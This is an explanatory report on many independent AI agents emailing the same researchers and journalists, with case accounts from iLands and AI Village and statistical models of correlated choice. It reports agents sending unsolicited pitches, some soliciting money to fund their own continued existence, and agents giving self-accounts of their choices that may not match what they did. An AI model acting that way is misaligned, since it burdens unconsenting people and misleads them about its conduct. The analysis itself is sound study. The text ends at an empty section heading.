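# How Many Independent AI Agents Come to Converge on the Same People

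## What convergence is and how an agent comes to pick a person

In September 2026 Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness and welfare, counted about 40 emails in one week from AI agents on iLands, a platform where people set up agents and let them look for paid work. Kaixin Tang, the platform's founder, apologised to Sebo and wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*).

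If Tang is right, this was a case of convergence, which is when many AI agents choose the same target without instructions to coordinate. The target here was a person, but it can also be an inbox, a project or a website.

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as web search, a browser and email. A chatbot waits for the next question after answering one, whereas an agent uses the result of each step to choose the next. People disagree about exactly where the line falls. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses four tests rather than choosing among the existing definitions. A system had to do most of a task without a person's input, break a broad objective into smaller ones (the paper's example is "make money"), cope with vague instructions, and be able to change things in the world,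 which is what lets an agent send email. Of the 30 products, 24 were released or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025.

Each agent has an operator, the person or company that sets it up and is responsible for it. The target often learns who the operator is late, or never. Julien Danjou, who works at the software company Mergify, describes one case in *An AI Agent Emailed Me*. He got a thoughtful pitch from someone called Elif who had read his posts about code review, and he wrote back to ask how many customers Elif had. He learned from the reply that Elif had none and was an AI agent whose operator, Lee, was an AI researcher in Arizona.

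### From a goal to a sent message

The goal is usually broad and names nobody. One agent described its assignment in an email to the security expert Bruce Schneier, who reprinted it in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026). The agent had a server, a metered budget for running the model, a digital wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to bring the wallet to $10. Its rules forbade it to use its operator's identity or forge documents. On iLands, the platform sets part of the goal. According to PawLogic's launch announcement, *iLands launches* (2026), all reasoning, communication and tool use consumes tokens, the units of text in which model use is priced, and an agent that runs out goes dormant. Neither arrangement mentions Schneier or Sebo; the agent picks the person after it has the goal and before it drafts the message.

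The best record of that stretch comes from AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives a group of agents computers, email accounts and periodic new goals, and publishes the logs. On Christmas Day 2025, when the goal was to do random acts of kindness, one agent emailed Rob Pike, a creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his life's work. Pike was furious. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) extracted the time-stamped log entries from the project's web page. At 18:37 UTC the agent noted that it had Pike's email address. It had found the address by adding ".patch" to the link for a change to Go's source code on the code-hosting site GitHub, which reveals the author's email. By 18:39 it had typed a subject line, and by 18:42 six paragraphs of thanks. At 18:43 it sent the email, checked its Sent folder to confirm, and began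 considering Brendan Eich, Linus Torvalds or Ken Thompson next.

Delivery took six minutes once the agent had an address. It is less clear how the agent chose Pike. The entries that Willison published describe Pike as "a legendary figure" and list his achievements, but they include no search that turned up his name. The model may have known it from training. Schneier suspects the same of the agents that write to him, since the text that models learn from must include many examples of people writing to him about security problems.

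In other cases the agent clearly found the person on the web. On 18 August 2026 Jay, the founder of a database tool called DB Pro, commented in a Hacker News thread where programmers tell each other what they are working on. The thread had more than a thousand comments. Two agents emailed him about his. He reprints both emails in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* and infers that the agents found the comment, read the product's website, found an address there and wrote to him. The first email, from iLands, named six competing products and offered a research brief for $20. The second, from the marketing agent of a company called Organ, mentioned his remark that two users had cancelled a rival's subscription and the 40% discount on his site, and asked whether the discount was making up for weak distribution. Jay had only the emails to work from, but the details in them are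 hard to explain any other way.

A public post can make a person findable, as the comment did for Jay. It can also keep a candidate on the shortlist or remove one. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an iLands agent that wrote to the news site Futurism under the name Yun and mentioned another outlet that "publishes a policy against AI-written submissions, so I didn't pitch". This is the agent's own account, and nobody has checked it against a log. If it is accurate, one sentence on a public page took an outlet off the list. A call for pitches would presumably have the opposite effect, and more efficiently than most pages, since it tends to give the subject, the fee and the address together.

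An agent can email only the people whose addresses it can find, which favours academics, maintainers of open-source software, journalists and founders of small companies. During two weeks in late 2025, the Claude agents in AI Village sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. By the project's own account, which Willison quotes, the agents invented most of the addresses, and a message to an invented address reaches nobody.

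Finally, the agent uses the post to write the opening line of its message. Ernie Smith, who runs the newsletter Tedium, got an email correcting the poem on his site's "page not found" screen, which repeats a myth about the origin of the 404 error code (*The Worst Spam Emails*, Tedium, 2026). An agent called Kudzu, running on somebody's laptop with orders to earn money, wrote to the newsroom of 404 Media, a technology news site, to dispute one of its articles. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) mentions another sender that had read the site's robots.txt, the file that lists which pages automated crawlers should leave alone. The sender found that the file did not block it and offered to audit the newsroom's crawler settings for $399.

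### What counts as convergence

The two emails to Jay are already a small case of convergence, because two agents on two platforms separately found him through the same comment. The definition sets no minimum number. It depends on how many separate decisions led to the messages, which distinguishes convergence from some older nuisances that look much the same to the recipient.

In a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, thousands of machines may send mail to one victim, but a single controller chose that victim. One party can also be behind many apparent senders without hijacking anything. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Dupré, 2026) found that Movchan Agency used invented publicists, some with AI-generated faces, to pitch stories to journalists. A reporter who received pitches from five of these publicists would have seen five different senders, though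 the same firm ran them all.

Bulk mail runs the other way, from one sender to many recipients, even when AI customises each message. In *Laying it on thick* (2026), the novelist Robin Sloan describes a rise in email that he thinks comes from a single kind of prompt: find 500 writers, bloggers and YouTubers, and send each a customised message about my project. In the pattern he describes, one person decides to promote one thing, and each recipient gets one message about it.

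A team of agents with a shared plan is the hardest of these cases to tell apart from independent convergence, as AI Village shows. Ten agents received a kickoff message for the kindness goal, with instructions to work in parallel and "avoid all clustering on the same attempt". Within minutes they had divided the work, with one taking open-source maintainers, another the AI community and a third bug fixes. They then sent hundreds of emails. Because this was a campaign by one operator's team, the shared plan is the first explanation to check when several messages reach the same person. Yet two of the agents seem to have picked the same two people despite the instruction to spread out. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agent running Claude Haiku wrote to Torvalds and Eich on Christmas Eve. A day later, the agent running Claude Opus, which had just thanked Pike,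 put both men on its own list of candidates. AI Digest's account is a model-written summary that carries a warning about errors, and the second agent may never have written to either man.

### Grades of independence

Agents that act "without any instruction to coordinate" can still have a lot in common. Even if they have never communicated, they may run on the same model, use the same search engine or seek the same kind of payment. It helps to sort cases into three grades.

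The strongest case of convergence would involve agents that run on different models and platforms and have different operators. Jay's two emails come closest so far, but they don't prove it. They came from separate platforms, iLands and Organ, but neither email included the name of the model that wrote it. An overlap is likely, because Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their 30 agents relied on just three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Agents writing from a dozen domains could easily be using only two or three models.

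In the middle grade, the agents have different owners but share a platform. Sebo's emails belong here, as far as anyone outside iLands can tell. PawLogic reports that its agents have separate memories and histories and run on several model families, though some share the same base model. It also reports that they hire one another, pool money and form groups, one of which appointed a spokesperson. Tang says a review found no platform directive and no human orchestration, but that leaves open whether some of the agents conferred with one another, and Tang has an obvious interest in the answer.

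The weakest grade is several copies of one agent under one operator. They can still converge if the operator gave them a general goal and each copy picked its own target, but they share nearly everything that could influence that choice.

Anyone interpreting a case needs the grade because it determines how much evidence the emails provide. If 40 messages came from near-copies, they are closer to one judgement that Sebo was the right person to ask than to 40 separate ones. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this: *n* answers, any two of which correlate at *ρ*, carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Forty picks would count as about eight independent ones at a correlation of 0.1, and about two at 0.5. Both correlations are invented to show how fast the evidence shrinks.

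The grade also affects who can do anything about convergence. An operator can switch off their own copies, and a platform can compare its agents' outgoing mail, but nobody has authority over both iLands and Organ.

The recipient will find it hard to work out the grade. Most of the agents in the index do not tell outsiders by default that they are AI, and those that do may name the wrong party. The email to Pike bore the name of the model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Willison saw people blame the model's maker, Anthropic, for an experiment the company had no part in. Organ's email stated that Organ's own agents operate it, which leaves it unclear which person is responsible for the message. Jonas Kgomo, a developer, got a pitch from an iLands agent that had seen his publishing tool on Hacker News. He writes in *When the Senders Are Machines* that he cannot tell from the text of an email what instructions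 the agent followed or whether a person reviewed it.

### Why definitions of spam fit badly

Most of the people who got these emails call them spam, and they are spam in the everyday sense of mail nobody asked for. Mail providers rely on a narrower working definition. Spamhaus, which says its blocklist protects more than three billion internet users, defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and bulk. Mail is unsolicited if the recipient never gave verifiable permission for it, and bulk if it belongs to a larger collection of messages "all having substantively identical content". Spamhaus considers unsolicited mail that isn't bulk to be normal email, and gives first-contact, job and sales enquiries as examples.

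Jay had not asked for the iLands message, so it meets the first half of the definition. But it discussed his product and his competitors, and would have made no sense in anybody else's inbox. Spamhaus's more technical test is whether the recipient's identity and context are irrelevant because the message would suit many other people equally well. The email fails that test too, so it counts as a sales enquiry.

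If 40 agents with 40 owners each write one such email to the same philosopher, each agent has sent a single tailored enquiry, which Spamhaus regards as normal. The bulk exists only in the philosopher's inbox, while the definition covers only bulk at the sender's end. That was reasonable when tailoring a message took a few minutes, as Jay points out, which limited how many anyone could send. Identical wording was therefore a fair sign of volume, but it no longer is when an agent can write a fresh observation for every recipient.

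Some agents' emails do fit Spamhaus's technical definition of spam. Some iLands agents offered 404 Media's reporters services unrelated to their work, such as descriptions of what appears on street-view maps, and those offers would suit any recipient equally well. A tailored email also doesn't prove that its sender wrote only one. Kgomo, who applies the same definition to his own pitch, notes that a single message does not reveal the size of the campaign behind it, and Sloan's hypothetical promoter has 499 other recipients. If iLands counts as the sender, rather than each agent on it, then the sender has sent many emails, though still without the identical content that the definition requires. Spamhaus also says that spam is about consent and has nothing to do with content. On that principle Sebo's 40 emails look much like spam, since he agreed to none of them, but each one falls outside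 the wording of the definition.

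## Reported cases: agents that wrote to the same researchers and journalists

The 40 emails Sebo received came from iLands, a platform that was then about six weeks old. PawLogic, founded by Kaixin Tang, launched it in late July 2026 as a phone app that lets anyone create an agent. Many of the agents have a character as well as a trade. The platform's home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, shows residents including a forensic anthropologist, a dragon healer turned researcher, and a small purple dinosaur that writes about science. The agents post and form bands inside the app, and they have email addresses, so they can also look for customers outside it.

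### The token budget

They have a reason to look, because everything an iLands agent does uses up tokens. These are credits that pay for activity on the platform rather than units of text, as the podcaster Conor Bronsdon explains in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (Bronsdon, 2026). In a comment on X that Tedium reproduced, Tang put the exchange rate at roughly 1,000 tokens to a dollar of computing. The platform had more than 27,000 agents at the time, and each spent an average of about 230 tokens, or 23 cents, a day. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, which would last between 13 and 43 days at that rate.

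A busy agent uses it up faster. Sarah Kelly, the iLands agent that Bronsdon paid for an article about its finances, said a short reply takes about ten tokens, an image 50 to 150, ten seconds of video up to 1,000, and a full day of work from a few hundred to a few thousand. These are the agent's own figures, though the exchange rate it gave matches Tang's.

With numbers like these, selling by email can be profitable even if almost nobody buys. A $20 sale brings in 20,000 tokens, enough for nearly three months of average spending. If an agent uses 200 tokens to find a person, read some of their work and write to them (a guess, since Sarah Kelly gave a figure only for the reply), one sale per hundred emails would cover all hundred. The agent's balance does not include the time the other 99 people spend reading its emails.

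Running out of tokens was less serious than some of the emails made it sound. An agent with no tokens enters a state iLands calls Deep Rest and wakes when it receives more. Tang counted 173 agents in that state, fewer than one in 150, and wrote that the company was paying a good part of the running costs. Still, Tangermann reports that the agent Yun told Futurism its draining budget made looking for work "a survival mechanic".

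The platform kept growing after the complaints. On 23 October 2026 iLands listed 77,508 active agents, all but 152 of them created on the platform. The population seems to have nearly tripled since Tang's earlier figure, though Tang may have counted differently.

### What the recipients counted

By 15 September, four recipients had publicly described the emails they received. Koebler reports Sebo's count and 404 Media's own experience, and notes that Dan Goodin of Ars Technica had already documented the iLands emails. Ernie Smith gives his count in Tedium, and Tangermann gives Futurism's.

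| Recipient | Emails from iLands agents | Period | Rough daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Sebo, philosopher | about 40 | the week from 9 September | 6 |
| Ernie Smith, newsletter writer | more than a dozen | three days to 11 September | more than 4 |
| Futurism, newsroom | more than a dozen | six weeks to 15 September | 0.3 |
| 404 Media, newsroom | three, with no overall total | a few hours on 15 September | too short to say |

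The daily rates are only loosely comparable. Sebo and Smith each counted one person's mail, while the newsrooms have several inboxes between them. Futurism's figure includes only emails whose subject lines said they came from an AI agent, so it leaves out any agent emails without that disclosure. It also covers six weeks that began soon after the launch, when there were presumably fewer agents. The average of one email every three days could reflect few emails in August and many in September, and Tangermann does describe the number as growing.

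Smith's emails arrived in clusters. He mentions half a dozen in two days in his article's subtitle, but more than a dozen in three days in the text, which he seems to have written later. He reproduced four that had arrived in the previous three hours. Some of Sebo's emails arrived within half an hour of each other.

Sebo reported at least 30 emails in a post on X and later about 40 in an email to 404 Media, calling the second figure a rough count. Neither figure shows how many agents sent them. Forty agents writing once each would be convergence, but if ten agents each wrote four times, the total would partly reflect persistence, which a platform could deal with far more easily.

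If every email came from a different agent, about one in 675 of the agents in Tang's count wrote to Sebo that week. Six emails a day is less surprising given that more than 99.8% of the agents on iLands could have sent him nothing. At the same rate, October's population would have sent him about 115 emails in a week.

### What the agents cited and asked for

Nearly all of the emails to Sebo opened by mentioning his research on AI consciousness, sentience, agency and welfare. Some only asked him questions, including one about embodiment, or whether and how having a body matters to a mind. Most asked for money, as a donation or as payment for work.

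The agents that wrote to Sebo had found someone who works on their subject, but those that wrote to 404 Media were much less selective. Koebler lists an agent that had found small mistakes in obscure out-of-print maps, another that offered to watch footage from exposed surveillance cameras and write down what happened, and a third that asked for a fee to explain what an AI agent is. A few offered something closer to journalism, such as a tip that agents were finding almost no buyers for what they were selling.

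Smith received more relevant offers and disliked them more. He writes about internet history, and the agents offered to do his research for about $25. He is a freelancer who needs the work himself, so he felt that the agents were after his job, and the offers insulted him mostly because they were relevant.

An agent will often explain why it picked the recipient, but the explanation may not describe how it made the choice. Dan Hon, a writer in Portland, Oregon, reprints an email from one agent in *Dan, stop encouraging it* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, Things That Caught My Attention. The agent said it was 18 days old, with no sales and a growing pile of unanswered letters. It was selling "walks", written descriptions of real places that it had looked at on Street View. It wrote that it had chosen Hon because a newsletter called Very Little Gravitas "felt like the right door to knock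 on". Very Little Gravitas is the name of the website where Hon lists his podcast guests, not of his newsletter. The agent had evidently come across the name somewhere, but it could easily have settled on Hon first and come up with the reason while drafting.

An agent called Carl offered Bronsdon theme music for his podcast for $25. Bronsdon wondered whether Carl had seen his public reply to a post about another iLands agent, so he asked. Carl answered that it had searched a podcast directory and written to several shows that cover AI agents. This too is an agent's account of its own behaviour, and Bronsdon had no log to check it against. But it is a more ordinary explanation than the one he had in mind, and any other agent could search the same directory.

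The prices are surprisingly similar. An iLands agent offered Jay, the DB Pro founder, a research brief for $20, and another offered 404 Media a fact-check for $20. Yun hoped to earn a first $20. Smith's correspondents and Carl wanted about $25. These agents were selling different things, so the similarity suggests a common source for the prices. The agents may share a model that tends to generate such figures for a small fee, or they may have drawn on other agents' listings on the platform, but the emails don't show which.

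### The people who study AI

Agents were writing to people like Sebo before iLands launched. In late February 2026, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher then at the University of Cambridge, received an email from a sender that described itself as Claude Sonnet, running as an autonomous agent with memory that lasted between sessions. The sender cited his paper *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality* and wrote that his work addressed "questions I actually face". Shevlin posted the email on X, and Landymore quotes the main passages in *Philosopher Studying AI Consciousness Startled When AI Agent Emails Him*.

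The agent's operator, Alexander Yue, took most of a month to come forward. Yue, a student of physics and computer science at Stanford, described the set-up to Fast Company for *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*. He had written 306 lines of code that gave a model memory, web access and a limited amount of credit, and had told it to decide for itself what it wanted to do and who it would become. By his account, the agent noticed that its credit was limited, began reading philosophy papers, and wrote to Shevlin and two other researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. Shevlin replied, but the agent never managed to read his answer, perhaps because of an error. The other two researchers did not write back.

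On 9 September, after moving to Google DeepMind, Shevlin posted another email, this one from an iLands agent called Pip. Pip was about 12 days old, interested in his work on machine minds, and looking for freelance work to pay for its tokens. Shevlin has now heard from agents on separate systems with separate operators, so his case, like Jay's, is a candidate for the strongest grade of convergence. The seven months between the two emails weaken the case somewhat, because by September anyone who searched for him, agent or human, could find articles about the first email. Fast Company also reports that other agents had already written to him after seeing his post about it.

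Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario* describes two more recipients. Cameron Berg, whose case The New York Times reported, had published a paper on the conditions under which language models report subjective experience. An agent named Isabella Cognita, running on Claude Opus 5, wrote to him offering its "first-person access" to the question to help with his research. Another agent asked Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, to fund its continued existence, saying that he had thought carefully about "AI welfare economics". That agent was probably Zack Addy, the forensic anthropologist on the iLands home page. iLands credits Zack with a letter that Ord shared publicly, and describes Zack as the earliest agent in its records with verified earnings in dollars.

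Yue's agent had limited credit, but neither it nor Isabella Cognita seems to have asked for money, so a need for income cannot fully explain why agents write to these people. The budget on iLands may explain why so many of its agents wrote to strangers, and why so many of their emails ended with a price. It does less to explain why they wrote to philosophers of mind in particular.

Bruce Schneier works on computer security rather than consciousness, and the two emails he reprinted on 2 September were just as well matched to his work. In the first, the agent with the $4.75 wallet listed what had stopped it from opening accounts around the web, and complained that websites treat a bot that declares itself exactly as they treat one that hides. The second reported a small survey of 497 servers on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. Of these, 257 made new users fill in an application, and eight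 of those forms contained an instruction meant to catch bots. Neither email asked for money. The first stated that it was not a request for anything, and the second suggested that the findings might be worth a link.

Schneier's case probably differs from Jay's. His title refers to agents in the plural, but one agent, or at least one operator, probably sent both emails. In the first email's delivery note, the agent identifies itself by the name of a website, and the second email links to a write-up on that website. If so, the emails show that the same agent or operator singled him out and wrote to him twice, and they are not evidence that separate agents chose him.

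### AI Village and the thank-you emails

In the best-known case before 2026, a few agents wrote to one stranger after another, which is the opposite of many agents converging on the same person. The agents were part of AI Village and all worked for one operator, Sage, when they sent thank-you emails at Christmas 2025. The log that Willison recovered shows Claude Opus 4.5 working through famous programmers: Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14, Guido van Rossum at 10:28 and Rob Pike at 10:43. Another agent in the project, running GPT-5.2, thanked the Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers.

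The table's email counts give a fair idea of how much people had to read, but a poor idea of how much they minded. Pike posted only a single email, yet he was angrier, at least in public, than any of the iLands recipients. He objected to being thanked for simple software by the product of an AI company that, in his view, had spent trillions on wasteful equipment.

AI Village also shows that problems are simpler to fix and investigate when there is one operator. Adam Binksmith, one of its creators, responded to Willison's article by saying that the team had updated the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited email, and that they were so far complying. He thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time, but conceded that the team should probably have made the change sooner. Willison could also check what the agent had done in the project's logs, whereas outsiders have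 had only the iLands emails themselves and what Tang chose to tell them.

Agents can also converge on a resource. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used an abandoned German wiki as a message board. If they all belonged to one company, however, they were not separately deployed.

### Who chose the recipients?

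The main testimony from the sending side is Tang's statement that there was no platform directive and no human orchestration. Tangermann could not independently verify Tang's identity, although Smith concluded that he appears to be a real person. Even if the statement is accurate, the platform could still have given the agents a good deal of encouragement.

The home page mentions a programme called First Paycheck and names the first agent to earn "external income" under it, which was paid $25 for a history of the Hoosac Tunnel. iLands gives no start date, so the programme may have come after the September emails. If it was already running, it specifically encouraged agents to find a customer outside the platform, which would fit Yun's remark about trying to earn a first $20 "from outside the platform". The company also advertises the results. In its entry for Pip, it boasts that one careful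 email to Shevlin led to a reply, a paid commission and a public debate. An agent or owner who reads that page could reasonably conclude that emailing philosophers is a good idea, though none of this instructs them to do it.

Some of the agents may also have shared information with each other. Zack, the agent that iLands says wrote to Ord, co-founded the Guild, a group of agents looking for jobs. If its members passed around the names of promising people, their emails would be less independent than they appeared to recipients. iLands' description of the Guild mentions skills and "real opportunities" but is too vague to show whether members shared names.

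Any of the agents' owners could also have told an agent to write to Sebo. Landymore raised this possibility about the February email to Shevlin, and added that nobody could be certain an AI had written it. He was thinking of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A month earlier, its agents' conversations had amazed people, until it emerged that a security flaw let humans speak through the agents and that many of the exchanges were fake. A reader of Schneier's blog similarly suspected that people were passing off their own odd behaviour as an autonomous model's. Schneier answered "Possibly", and added that both emails read like AI. He may be right about the style, but it doesn't show whether a person told the model whom to write to.

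Yue's account, if true, largely answers the doubt about the February email. There is no such account for the emails to Sebo. One owner with an interest in AI welfare could have been behind one email, or several if they ran several agents, but for owners to be behind all 40, many of them would have had to think of the same philosopher in the same week. Some probably got the idea from Shevlin's post of Pip's letter, which went up on 9 September, the day Sebo noticed his first emails, and eventually drew more than a million views. On the whole, though, it seems likelier that the agents picked most of the recipients. The offers to 404 Media, which came from the same platform in the same days, were so badly matched to the newsroom that it is hard to imagine a person choosing to send them there.

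Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who studies animal minds, had a different objection to the email Shevlin received. When Shevlin remarked that such an email would have seemed like science fiction a couple of years earlier, Birch replied that in a way it still was, since chatbots can now write science fiction fluently. In his view, Claude has in effect been told to play an assistant that is humble, curious, unsure whether it is conscious, and keen to keep up with the latest papers, and it could just as well play somebody quite different. Shevlin answered that his remark was about getting a thoughtful email from an autonomous agent, not about consciousness. He later told Fast Company that models tend to talk about consciousness because people do, and models learn from what people write.

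Birch was interpreting one email, but his explanation applies to many. If the persona comes from how a company trains its model, every agent running on that model starts out with it, whoever the operator is. An agent given free time and a character preoccupied with its own consciousness will look for the few people who write about AI consciousness.

The evidence about the models is consistent with this. All four agents identified themselves as versions of Claude: Yue's agent, Isabella Cognita, the agent with the $4.75 wallet and the agent that thanked Pike. But four cases are very few, and Claude may simply be popular with people who build such agents. Only two of the four wrote about consciousness, so Birch's persona could not explain why agents chose Schneier or Pike.

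### The emails nobody wrote about

Almost everything known about these emails comes from recipients who chose to write about them publicly. They are journalists, newsletter writers and academics with a following on X, who can use a strange email in their work. The incidents in the table, together with the single iLands emails to Jay, Hon, Shevlin and Ord and the few to Bronsdon, total about 75 messages, plus whatever 404 Media did not count. The platform had at least 27,000 agents.

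The gap has two possible explanations. Most of the agents may never have emailed anyone outside iLands, in which case the handful of people who have spoken up received a large share of all the mail. Convergence would then be severe, and the normal result of letting agents act freely. Or the agents may have written to thousands of people, most of whom deleted one or two emails and thought no more about it. Convergence would then be a problem for a few people in unusual fields, and Sebo would be an extreme case in a fairly even spread. His emails would still need explaining, because they were about his own work and cannot have reached him by chance. iLands could settle the question by publishing how many emails its agents sent and to how many different addresses.

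The counts also leave out other channels. iLands reports that 5,210 of its agents had been active on X by late October, and a person may well get replies and mentions there from agents that never sent an email.

People are probably also more likely to publish accounts of agents that annoyed them. Somebody who paid an agent $20 and got a decent piece of research has little reason to write an article about it. Bronsdon is an exception. He paid Sarah Kelly $5 for its article and another $3 for a longer version, and published the results.

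Jay's case is more telling because he bought nothing and was still fairly positive. He could not fault the targeting of the iLands email, and thought a human consultant might have sent the one from Organ. Both agents had said what they were, which he preferred to an automated email disguised as a personal note. He described the two emails as "relevant, brief, and open about how they were produced". His complaint was about the exchange as a whole. He had posted on Hacker News to talk to people there, and got sales pitches in his inbox that cost the senders almost nothing but took him time to read. He received only two such emails, and could easily have been much less generous about the fortieth.

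The candour that Jay liked also affects which cases become known. iLands agents write from the company's own domain and usually introduce themselves, so the reporters at 404 Media could find their emails by searching for a single word. Someone who received 40 emails from agents running on 40 private servers would have no shared term to search for, and might take them for ordinary mail from strangers. iLands may therefore dominate the reports partly because its agents are easy to recognise. Yue's agent also said it was an AI, but it didn't name a platform, and Shevlin's followers waited weeks for its operator to identify himself.

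## Theory: why separate choices fall on the same person

Agents can converge on the same person without communicating or seeing whom the others have chosen, much as tourists who have never met can end up in the same restaurant queue because they bought the same guidebook. The agents' choices may have a shared cause, such as running on the same model, reading the same search results, starting from similar instructions or pursuing the same reward. With thousands of agents, even a weak shared cause can have a large effect.

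### The person at the top of the list

iLands had about 27,000 agents in September 2026, by its founder's count. Assuming that 1% of them send one email each on any given day, they send 270 emails a day. Assuming also that there are 2,000 people they might plausibly write to, each person would get an average of 0.135 emails a day, or about one a week, if every agent picked a recipient at random.

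The third assumption is that all the agents share one ranking of the 2,000 people and choose each person with a probability proportional to 1/rank. An agent is then half as likely to choose the second person as the first, and a tenth as likely to choose the tenth. The first-ranked person gets about 33 emails a day, the tenth about 3.3, and the thousandth about one a month. Nearly nine in ten people get less mail than they would if the agents were equally likely to choose anyone.

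The average is still 0.135 emails per person per day, and no agent has sent more than one email. Someone at the platform who watched only those two figures couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Real choices need not follow 1/rank, but some evidence suggests they can be about that steep. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) put 120 questions, such as who is the best estate agent in Warsaw, to four models with web search, and compared the answers with a list of 939 professionals on LinkedIn. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in a company that sells this kind of measurement. The models named only 26 people on the list. Of the mentions of these 26, the most-named person took 21.9%, the top three 45.3% and the top ten 79.7%. A 1/rank rule applied to 26 people would give 26%, 48% and 76%. So close a match is probably partly luck, since the 26 worked in different cities and trades and the list included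 only a small fraction of the people the models named. Still, it makes the assumption look reasonable.

### Busy days and empty days

The ranking explains why some people get more email than others. A shared cause can also make one person's mail vary sharply from day to day. Let *N* be the number of agents sending an email, *p* the chance that any one of them picks a particular person, and *r* the correlation between two agents' choices. If *r* is zero, one agent's choice tells you nothing about another's. The person gets *Np* emails on average, with a variance of

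*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent choices. The part inside grows with the number of agents, because each agent has *N* − 1 others to agree with. The same correction can reduce forty emails to about eight independent judgements.

If 270 agents each have a 1% chance of emailing a person on a given day, that person receives an average of 2.7 emails a day. If the agents choose independently, the standard deviation is about 1.6, so most days bring between one and four emails. A correlation of only 0.05 between any two agents' choices leaves the mean at 2.7 but raises the standard deviation to about 6.2. With that correlation, once one agent has picked the person, the chance that any other given agent does the same rises from 1% to about 6%.

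The formula alone does not determine how the emails are spread across days. A standard further assumption is a beta-binomial model, in which all the agents' chances of picking the person rise and fall together from day to day. The person would then get no emails on about six days in ten, and ten or more on about one day in eleven. If the agents chose independently, a day with ten or more would occur about once in six years. The monthly average would be much the same in both cases, so it would not reveal the days with many emails.

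Nobody has measured *r* for agents choosing whom to email, but a related result suggests that 0.05 is not unreasonably high. Żatuchin found a correlation of 0.258 between different answers to the same question. This figure can't be used directly in the formula because it is the correlation in whether answers named anybody at all, not in whom they named.

Identical agents do not necessarily cause these surges. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) considers agents that share a resource with limited capacity. If each agent independently uses it with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, overloads are predictable. Surges arise when the agents reason in similar ways from the same history, because they then act together. Having each agent randomize its choices independently would even out the demand on one person from day to day, but it would not help the first-ranked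 person much if every agent still favoured that person.

### Similar models

The most obvious shared cause is the model. Two agents that run on the same model have learned from the same text, so they will tend to produce the same names. Many agents with different owners must share a model, because few model families are in wide use.

Agents on different models may not be much more independent than agents on the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. Models that know the right answer will agree for that reason alone, so the researchers looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%.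 On another, with 349 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. The models in the study are now old, but if that pattern has continued, today's models are more alike than the ones it tested.

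One possible reason is distillation, or training a model on another model's output. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in how agents use tools. They gave 18 models customer-service tasks and separated the steps that every successful model took from the optional ones. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both began with an optional step that GPT-5 skipped, looking up the customer by email address. Across all the tasks, the version of Kimi-K2 that reasons before answering matched Claude Sonnet's optional choices 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than another Claude model did.

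This resemblance does not prove that Moonshot trained Kimi-K2 on Claude's output, but distillation can evidently pass habits from one company's model to another's. The researchers tested this by training a small model from a third company on 200 records of Claude at work. On a scale from 0 to 1, its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to a model whose output was not used in the training fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

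The gap between families was also fairly small. On the full measure of tool use, pairs from the same company scored about 87% and the one pair from different companies scored 81%. An operator who switches companies may therefore gain less independence than expected. However, these results come from retail, airline and telecoms tasks, such as looking up a customer, which are very different from choosing a philosopher.

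Some measurements of similarity are weaker evidence than they seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But the error is the forecast minus the outcome, so any two models' errors have the outcome in common. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out more generally that agreement is excessive only relative to a baseline for how independent models would behave, and that someone has to choose that baseline. Two models that get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree often, even if neither has influenced the other.

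The same problem arises with people. If someone asked ten human experts who works on the moral status of AI, several would probably say Sebo. An agent that also names Sebo may simply be right, in which case its model would not be the cause of the overlap.

*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models favour already prominent people. When asked to recommend scientists, models favoured highly cited, productive and senior ones. This preference would make different models' remembered rankings similar near the top, where they choose from.

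If the agents used ten models with completely unrelated rankings instead of sharing one model, the busiest recipients in the example would get three or four emails a day instead of 33. Real models' rankings are far more similar than that, so giving half the agents a different company's model would probably reduce the load much less. The change would also matter mainly for agents that choose from memory, because agents that all search the web first may still find the same people.

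### The same search results

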